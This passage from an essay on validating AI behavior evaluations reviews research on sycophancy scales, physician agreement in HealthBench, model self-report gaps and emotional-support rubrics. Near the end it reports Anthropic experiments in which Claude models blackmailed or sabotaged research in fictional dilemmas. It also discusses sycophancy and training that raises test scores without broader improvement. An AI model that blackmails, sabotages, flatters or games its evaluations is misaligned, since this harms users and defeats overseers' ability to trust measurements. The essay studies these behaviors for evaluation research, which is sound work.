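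Noise probably weakens these correlations too. On average, raters scored only about a third of the sessions, and many of the therapists worked in clinical trials that trained and supervised them to a similar standard. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* found a relationship, using competence ratings with a reliability of 0.84. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a test of another competence scale, found none. It gives the scale's uncertain reliability and the study's low statistical power as possible reasons.

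The kind of therapy may matter as well. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a meta-analysis of cognitive behavioral therapy that found larger correlations between competence and outcomes (0.38 for depression and 0.24 for mixed disorders). But Power and colleagues note that this analysis covered only seven studies. Ratings from real sessions also depend partly on the patient, who can influence how the therapist behaves and therefore how competent the therapist looks. Some researchers recommend role-plays in which every therapist treats the same standardized patient, much as a benchmark gives every tutor the same problem.

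Across different kinds of therapy, the alliance between therapist and patient predicts outcomes better than the therapist's competence does. Fluckiger, Wampold and Horvath (2018) found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome in 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients. Patients who are already improving may feel better about their therapist, which could explain part of the correlation. Even so, someone evaluating a support chatbot would be unwise to score only its techniques.

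The correlation of 0.17 for therapists' competence falls within the range of 0.11 to 0.18 that the MET project found between teachers' observation scores and math gains in another class, so the pattern seen in teaching also appears in therapy.

### Which behaviors need an outcome

To choose the right evidence, a developer has to ask whether people want a behavior for its effects or for its own sake. This distinction is similar to the one between successful teaching and good teaching.

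| Claim about a model | Evidence that would support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its emotional support helps people | How people feel later, compared with people randomly assigned to something else | Outcomes are slow and noisy |
| Its health advice improves health | What users do and how their health changes | Same, and serious harm may be rare |
| It doesn't flatter | Its replies in many situations, judged against a definition of flattery | Telling flattery from warmth or justified praise |
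| It is honest | Whether what it tells users fits the evidence it has | Finding the situations in which it would mislead |

Support that sounds empathic but leaves people more distressed has failed. Honesty doesn't depend on later outcomes in this way, because a model that tells a user an unwelcome truth has been honest even if the user ignores it. An evaluator of honesty therefore needs a clear definition of it and enough varied situations to test it in.

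Claims about sycophancy can concern the reply itself, such as whether it flatters the user, or its effects, such as whether the flattery does harm. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, cite evidence that flattering advice made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Such evidence is a reason to care about a sycophancy score, but it doesn't show that a particular score measures sycophancy.

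### What physicians agree on

Developers often judge health advice by professional standards instead of outcomes. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, uses a model to check replies to health questions against written criteria. To test how well models do this, OpenAI also asked physicians whether replies in 3,671 conversations met particular criteria, and two to five physicians judged each case.

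*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical models, reports that the physicians matched one another with a macro F1 of 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. Gemma 4 31B matched the physicians slightly better, at 0.70, but as with the judge in TutorBench, this may only mean that its answers are more typical than any one physician's.

*MeditronFO* also compared its own judge's scores with those of OpenAI's judge. The gap varied by type of criterion, so a single average correction, like the one Sunkavalli applied to essay scores, could not make the two sets of scores comparable.

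*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between individual physicians were small and that most disagreement was specific to the case, so replacing a few unusually harsh physicians wouldn't solve it. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information that could have settled the question, but no higher than usual when the medical question was itself ambiguous. Adding the missing information should therefore help, but only a little, because it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

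*HealthBench Professional*, the 2026 successor, deals with disagreement while physicians are writing the rubrics. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. For each example, three or more physicians write and revise the criteria in three phases. This should remove careless or eccentric criteria, but as with TutorBench, other experts might have chosen different ones. A dominant member could also sway the group.

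Neither benchmark tracks patients' health. Both can support the claim that a model's advice meets standards physicians accept, but showing that people become healthier by using the model requires a trial.

### Groups known to differ

When there is no outcome to compare a score against, a developer can test whether the score separates groups that should clearly differ. For sycophancy, the developer can instruct one chatbot to flatter users and another to challenge them, then check that the first scores higher.

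Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, applied this test to a questionnaire for conversations with no right answer, such as one about a quarrel with a friend. They began with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. In the first study, 291 people each read one conversation and rated the chatbot on every statement. Rehani and colleagues removed statements that didn't fit a clear pattern, revised the rest, and tested the revised statements on another 291 people.

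Eight statements remained, in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (trying too hard to please) and excitement. The next table gives results from the second study and scores from three model judges (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The gaps are differences between the flattering and challenging chatbots' scores on a five-point scale.

| Part of the scale | Example | Gap, human raters | Gap, model judges | Correlation with perceived empathy | Correlation with trust |
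|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 1.76 | 2.24–2.55 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | 1.65 | 1.97–2.45 | 0.09 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.42 | 1.85–2.21 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

On the whole scale, people's ratings of the two chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random rating of the flattering chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the challenging one about 95% of the time. With 295 new people and different conversations, the difference was 1.57 standard deviations, and the flattering chatbot's rating would be higher about 87% of the time by the same calculation.

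The scale can therefore detect blatant flattery, but it may not be able to rank two ordinary chatbots, which probably differ much less.

The statements about agreement are also a problem, because a chatbot scores as more sycophantic for supporting the user's view and less sycophantic for disagreeing or questioning assumptions. If the user is plainly right, a chatbot that agrees will look more sycophantic than one that quibbles. The test should also have included chatbots that agree only when they have good reason to. If they scored the same as the flatterers, the scale would be measuring agreement rather than sycophancy.

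In the second and third studies, people also rated more sycophantic chatbots as more empathic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24. The table shows that this overlap comes from agreement and excitement, not obsequiousness. Some of it may be a halo effect, in which people who like a chatbot rate it highly on everything pleasant. Some of it is probably real, since Rehani and colleagues cite research showing that models trained to be warm become more sycophantic. A developer who minimized the total sycophancy score might therefore end up with a colder chatbot.

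Rehani and colleagues conclude that model judges can do what human raters do. The judges put the two chatbots in the right order, but their ratings showed a difference in excitement four to five times as large as people's ratings did. The judges seem to have classified one chatbot as sycophantic and then scored it high on everything. The models rated all 838 conversations and people rated only some, but this probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, since the gap in people's ratings was just 0.40 in the second set of conversations as well.

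Comparing more than two groups makes a test stricter. Yu and Rau wrote replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", and about 1,000 people rated them. Ratings of sycophancy rose across the levels, with the largest jump between mildly supportive and openly approving replies. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell as flattery increased. But people also trusted the critical replies less, so a developer can't use trust to tell whether replies are free of flattery.

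Yu and Rau asked people to rate six statements, one of which was that the assistant would have taken the user's side even if the user had plainly behaved badly. Someone who has seen only one reply has to guess whether that's true, but a developer can test it by describing the same quarrel to the chatbot twice, once from each person's side. If the chatbot tells each person that they were right and the other was to blame, the developer knows that at least one reply is wrong without having to know which.

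### Several traits measured in several ways

A score can pass a test on known groups and still mostly measure something else. For example, a model that refuses bad requests may still flatter users. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a judge score 8,830 replies from Gemini models for both refusal and sycophancy. The verdict on whether the model refused explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores, partly because many prompts, such as requests for praise of the user's intelligence, contained nothing to refuse.

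Even that overlap may be an overestimate, because the same judge gave both scores and may have shown a halo effect. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models under test, and its own average score was the least sycophantic. Keough and members of Keough's immediate circle, including family, checked the judge's scores.

A better design measures several traits with several methods. If the scores are valid, different methods should rank models similarly on the same trait, and scores for different traits shouldn't correlate merely because they come from the same method.

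*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) comes close to this design. Contreras gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about their own behavior, which each model answered 30 times. The answers were very consistent and fell into five traits. The models also replied to 20 everyday prompts. Three model judges rated all 2,500 replies, excluding those by models from the judge's own company, and 151 people rated some of the replies. The table shows how closely the methods agreed about the 25 models.

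| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
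| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

On average, the models' self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09, while people's ratings correlated with those of model judges at 0.51. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People rated it more reliably than any other trait and largely agreed with the model judges, but the self-reports had no clear relationship with either set of ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

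Correcting for noise leaves four of the five correlations between the models' self-reports and people's ratings close to zero, so noise explains little of the disagreement. The fifth, for verbosity, rises from 0.40 to 0.71, though with only 25 models the uncorrected figure could still be due to chance. The wording of the questionnaire also mattered a great deal, since multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in an unrelated order (a correlation of −0.07). A developer therefore shouldn't ask a model whether it is cautious or sycophantic and treat the answer as a measurement.

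The comparison is less useful for deciding whether model judges are worse than people. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at 0.44, which Contreras treats as evidence of a known bias. But people's ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. Without that noise, their correlation with word count would be about 0.44 ÷ √0.31, or 0.79, so people may rely on length almost as much as the judges do.

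This design can show that a method fails, as self-report did here, or that two traits aren't separate. Agreement between methods is good evidence that they measure something in common, but that may not be the trait they are meant to measure.

### Raters with independent errors

Agreement between raters is much stronger evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on agreement between model judges to validate a rubric for emotional support. The study scored 49 models in short conversations with GPT-5.5, which played the person seeking support.

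The main finding is a good reason to keep criteria separate. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale for knowing when not to give advice, but its average over all nine criteria was only 0.32 lower. A simple instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, so the model could hold back advice but didn't by default.

Huang and colleagues argue that people disagree too much about emotional support to provide a standard, citing correlations of about 0.45 between raters. Their five model judges reached 0.84 as a group, but this compares a group of models with individual people. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of five people who correlate at 0.45 would give a reliability of 0.80, and averaging ten would give 0.89. Huang and colleagues also object that people's disagreements depend on culture and identity, which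 averaging can hide. That is a good reason to recruit several groups of people and report their ratings separately, but it doesn't justify leaving people out.

In their own comparison with people, the rubric scores correlated with human ratings of real support conversations at only about 0.40, and at only 0.15 using a method better suited to tied ratings. More convincingly, they built artificial models with particular strengths and weaknesses and predicted how the models would score on the rubric, and 13 of the 16 predictions were right. This shows that the rubric responds to intended changes in behavior, but not that people in distress feel better after talking to a high-scoring model.

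Because model judges share some errors, their agreement can't reveal how much of a score is a common mistake. Three different methods can provide a check. If they measure the same trait and their errors are unrelated, the correlation of method A with the trait is:

correlation of A with the trait = √(correlation of A and B × correlation of A and C ÷ correlation of B and C)

If human ratings, model judges' ratings and a text count all correlate with one another at 0.50, the formula gives each a correlation of √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 0.50), or 0.71, with the trait.

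For responsiveness in Contreras's table, the formula gives the model judges a correlation of √(0.53 × 0.59 ÷ 0.18), or 1.32. No correlation can exceed 1, so either the figures are off by chance or at least one assumption is wrong. The judges' ratings and the models' self-reports may both reflect an idea of a helpful assistant that people don't share. Contreras suspects something of this kind but can't rule out chance with only 25 models. A developer who had compared the self-reports only with the judges' ratings would have found a respectable correlation of 0.53 and no sign of a problem.

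Even a result below 1 doesn't prove that the errors are unrelated. For example, people, judges and text counts could all give long replies higher scores. The check is most convincing when the methods differ as much as possible and the developer has ruled out obvious shared influences such as length.

### Situations the model hasn't trained on

People expect a model to be honest everywhere, but an evaluator can only test some situations. If a model behaves well in all of 300 randomly chosen situations, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 ÷ 300). That limit applies only to situations like those in the sample, and it is especially misleading when the developer has trained the model on similar cases.

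Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem at Anthropic. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

| Training text | Amount | Misbehavior in the test |
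|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with Claude behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, usually with Claude explaining its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More text of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows have nearly the same score, but the low score of the model trained on advice conversations is better evidence of a general tendency to behave well. In those conversations, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it, so the test was still a new kind of situation for that model. The same model also showed the least misaligned behavior overall on a separate automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehavior on such audits.

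Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

These results support the prediction that scores used as targets improve faster than the behavior they stand for. Kutasov and colleagues add that training directly for a test can make it less able to detect a problem that remains. But the advice conversations show that a better score can reflect broader improvement when training teaches the reasons for good behavior. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, had a similar benefit. Combined with fictional stories about well-behaved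 AIs, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories closely resembled the test.

The same design would work for flattery. A developer could train a model not to flatter users in disagreements about facts, then test it on family quarrels, business plans and requests for praise. If flattery fell only in disagreements about facts, the model would have learned a narrower habit than the developer wanted. Testing in new situations doesn't correct for a biased judge, so the developer should also have people rate some of the test conversations without telling them which model wrote the replies.
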